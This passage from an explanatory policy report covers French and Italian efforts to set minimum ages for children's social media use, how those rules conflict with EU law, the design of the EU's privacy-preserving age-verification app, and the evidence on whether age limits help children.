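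On 14 August the court struck down the ban. It accepted that protecting children from addiction, harassment and fraud was a legitimate aim, according to *法国宪法委员会否决15岁以下社媒禁令* (罗, 2026). But it found the ban too broad, because parliament had not distinguished between platforms by their functions and actual risks, or between children by their maturity and family situation. The court also objected that the law would in effect require every user to prove their age, with too few rules on how to do this and protect privacy.

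President Macron asked the government for a stronger bill. He wants parliament to adopt it by spring 2027, according to Telecompaper's *French court blocks social media ban for under-15s*. The article also reports that former prime minister Gabriel Attal called for a referendum. The presidential election is due that same spring, so a delay would not be surprising.

In November, Italy's governing coalition proposed its age limits as an amendment to a security decree that parliament must convert into law by 21 December. Parliamentary sources considered approval almost certain, according to *Italy set to introduce social media curbs for teenagers* (Amante and Armellini, 2026), but the amendment does not appear to have passed by early December.

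The Italian text is more detailed than the French one. Platforms, including video services such as YouTube, would check ages through the EU's digital identity wallets, which are phone apps that store official documents. The communications regulator, AGCOM, would have nine months to write the technical rules. It could give a platform 20 days to correct a breach and then restrict the service. Users with accounts at least eight years old would be exempt from the check, which would spare many adults. Parliament may lower the age for an independent account from 16 to 15 to match the KIDS Act, according to Il Post's *Cosa c'è nella proposta della maggioranza per vietare i social ai minori* (2026).

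The opposition objects mainly to putting the social media ban in the security decree, because the decree also contains measures against juvenile crime. In *Social vietati agli under 13 con un emendamento al dl Sicurezza*, Cavalli (2026) points out that it is odd to treat 14-year-olds as mature enough for prison but not for social media.

### Why national limits can conflict with EU law

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they create for children, under the Commission's supervision.

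The DSA is meant to be the same across the EU, so member states may not add their own duties for platforms on matters it covers. EU law also makes the country where an online company is established mainly responsible for regulating it, and for most of the big social networks that country is Ireland. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not impose general duties on platforms based in other member states. If every member state could do so, a company might have to satisfy 27 versions of the same rule.

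EU law still leaves some room for national rules. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission recognised that a state may set a minimum age for certain services, and recommended that platforms verify ages where a state has done so in line with EU law. A state therefore takes less legal risk by regulating children's access than by regulating platforms. The French law followed this approach. In the wording published by the Assemblée nationale, the article bars children under 15 from social networks but gives platforms no instructions. France notified the draft to the Commission, which replied with a detailed opinion about two weeks before the final negotiations, according to the Sénat. The Commission uses such opinions to warn that a national draft may obstruct the single market.

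French legislators therefore risked breaching EU law if they set detailed rules on age checks, but without such rules the ban failed in the constitutional court. The Italian amendment varies the limits by age, involves parents and specifies how to check ages, all of which would help answer the French court's objections. But it also places duties directly on platforms and lets an Italian regulator restrict companies based in Ireland, so it seems more exposed to a challenge under EU law. Il Post reports that an earlier Italian bill stalled because the Commission had asked member states not to legislate alone while it prepared the KIDS Act.

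A common EU age would remove most of this conflict but leave the question of rights unsettled. Techdirt's *French Constitutional Council Blocks Under-15 Social Media Ban* (2026) argues that the ruling should concern every other EU country, but a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *French child social media ban ruling unlikely to stop EU action* expects it to have little effect on EU policymakers. The lawyer is probably right in the short term, because the French court applied the French constitution and the KIDS Act varies its limits by age. However, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects expression and privacy, and the Court of Justice could ask many of the same questions.

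### Softer wording at Antibes and the G7

By the Antibes summit in June, the two governments had moved away from a single EU age. In paragraph 39 of the *Dichiarazione congiunta*, they still support a digital age of majority, but "nel rispetto delle competenze nazionali" (with respect for national powers), and they no longer call the age an EU one or the approach "harmonised". They also want age checks to fit each country's jurisdiction and circumstances. They no longer mention the signs or the exchange of good practice.

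The most likely explanation is that a promise to follow a common EU age would have been awkward while the French ban was going through parliament. Reuters' *French Parliament’s committee approves social media ban for under-15s* (2026) reports that Macron wanted the ban in force by September. The Antibes text does improve on the May declaration in one respect, by naming the DSA and the 2025 guidelines as the rules to enforce and calling for services that are safe by design.

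The G7 countries had agreed on even less at their ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May. Their declaration, G7 (2026), supports common principles for a safe digital space for minors. The ministers want companies and governments to reduce risks, parents to have better tools, and children to learn to recognise synthetic content. They are particularly concerned about chatbots and AI-generated abuse images. They do not propose a minimum age, although France, which chaired the meeting, had called for an EU minimum age less than four weeks earlier.

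### An age check with the EU app

Any age limit needs a way of checking ages, and the simplest way, uploading an identity card to every platform, would create a serious privacy risk. The Commission has therefore developed an app that separates proof of age from proof of identity. France and Italy were among the first five countries to test it. Suppose Giulia, who is 16, wants to join a video platform that requires users to be at least 15:

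1. Giulia proves her age once to an approved issuer, such as a public authority or a bank, for example with her electronic identity card.
2. The issuer sends her phone a batch of digitally signed certificates. Each confirms that the holder is at least 15, without a name or date of birth.
3. The platform asks for proof of age. Giulia approves the request, and the app sends one certificate.
4. The platform checks that the signature belongs to an approved issuer. It learns that the user is old enough and nothing else.
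5. The app never uses that certificate again, so two platforms cannot compare certificates and discover that they have the same user.

The issuer knows who Giulia is but should not learn where she uses the certificates. The age check should show the platform only that a new user is old enough, not who she is. Nobody should be able to link what the two know. Single-use certificates do not fully guarantee this, because an issuer and a platform that both kept copies could match them. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this matching by using a mathematical method that lets the phone prove it holds a valid certificate without showing it. The Commission's published design provides for such proofs as an additional protection.

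The app can also fail in less technical ways. Giulia could pass the check for her 12-year-old brother, or he could borrow her phone. The platform may still identify Giulia from her phone number, contacts or photographs, because the app protects her identity only during the check. Some teenagers have no suitable document, particularly in France, where identity cards are optional. The better the app hides who is using a certificate, the harder it is to notice that one adult is passing checks for dozens of children.

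### Whether a common age limit would help

The best argument for a common limit is that families cannot easily solve the problem alone. A child who leaves a social network while her friends stay loses part of her social life. In a 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American university students on average wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if others stayed, but would have paid about $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. The participants were adults, but the pressure on a 13-year-old is unlikely to be weaker. An EU limit would also be more practical than national ones, because platforms could build one system and a French teenager could not avoid the rule by appearing to be in Italy.

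The evidence that a limit would improve children's mental health is much weaker. Il Post reports that experts broadly agree that social media use is correlated with poorer mental health among the young, but not on whether one causes the other. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. Experiments avoid this problem, and the largest found small effects. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid about 35,000 American users to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, some for six weeks and others for one. The longer break improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. These users were also adults, and they left individually, so the study cannot show what happens when a whole school class leaves.

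Supporters reply that governments need not wait for proof of an average effect when some children suffer grooming, blackmail or harassment. This is a fair reason to act, but it supports rules on contacts and design at least as much as it supports a ban. Australia introduced the first national ban, for under-16s, in December 2025 and should eventually provide better evidence. Its government announced in January that platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts. That is more than the number of Australian children aged 8 to 15, which means many children must have had several accounts. The figure does not show whether the ban has made children happier.

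The loss of anonymity affects everyone, because a platform must also check adults to identify children. The EU app addresses much of this concern if governments use its strongest privacy protections and an independent body inspects the issuers. Even then, people who fear the state, such as whistleblowers or undocumented migrants, may not trust the app and may stop posting. Exempting old accounts, as Italy proposes, would reduce the number of checks but not help new users.

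Some children will certainly get around an age limit. When the United Kingdom began requiring age checks for pornography and some other content in July 2025, the Swiss company Proton reported that sign-ups to its VPN, a service that can hide a user's location, rose by more than 1,400 per cent. Many of the new customers were presumably adults who disliked the checks. An age limit can still work imperfectly, because a network becomes much less attractive once most of a child's friends have left. Children who stay by posing as adults are more worrying, since the platform would give them none of the protections designed for minors. The EU therefore has good reason to make the safest settings the default for any user who has not proved their age, whatever minimum age it chooses.
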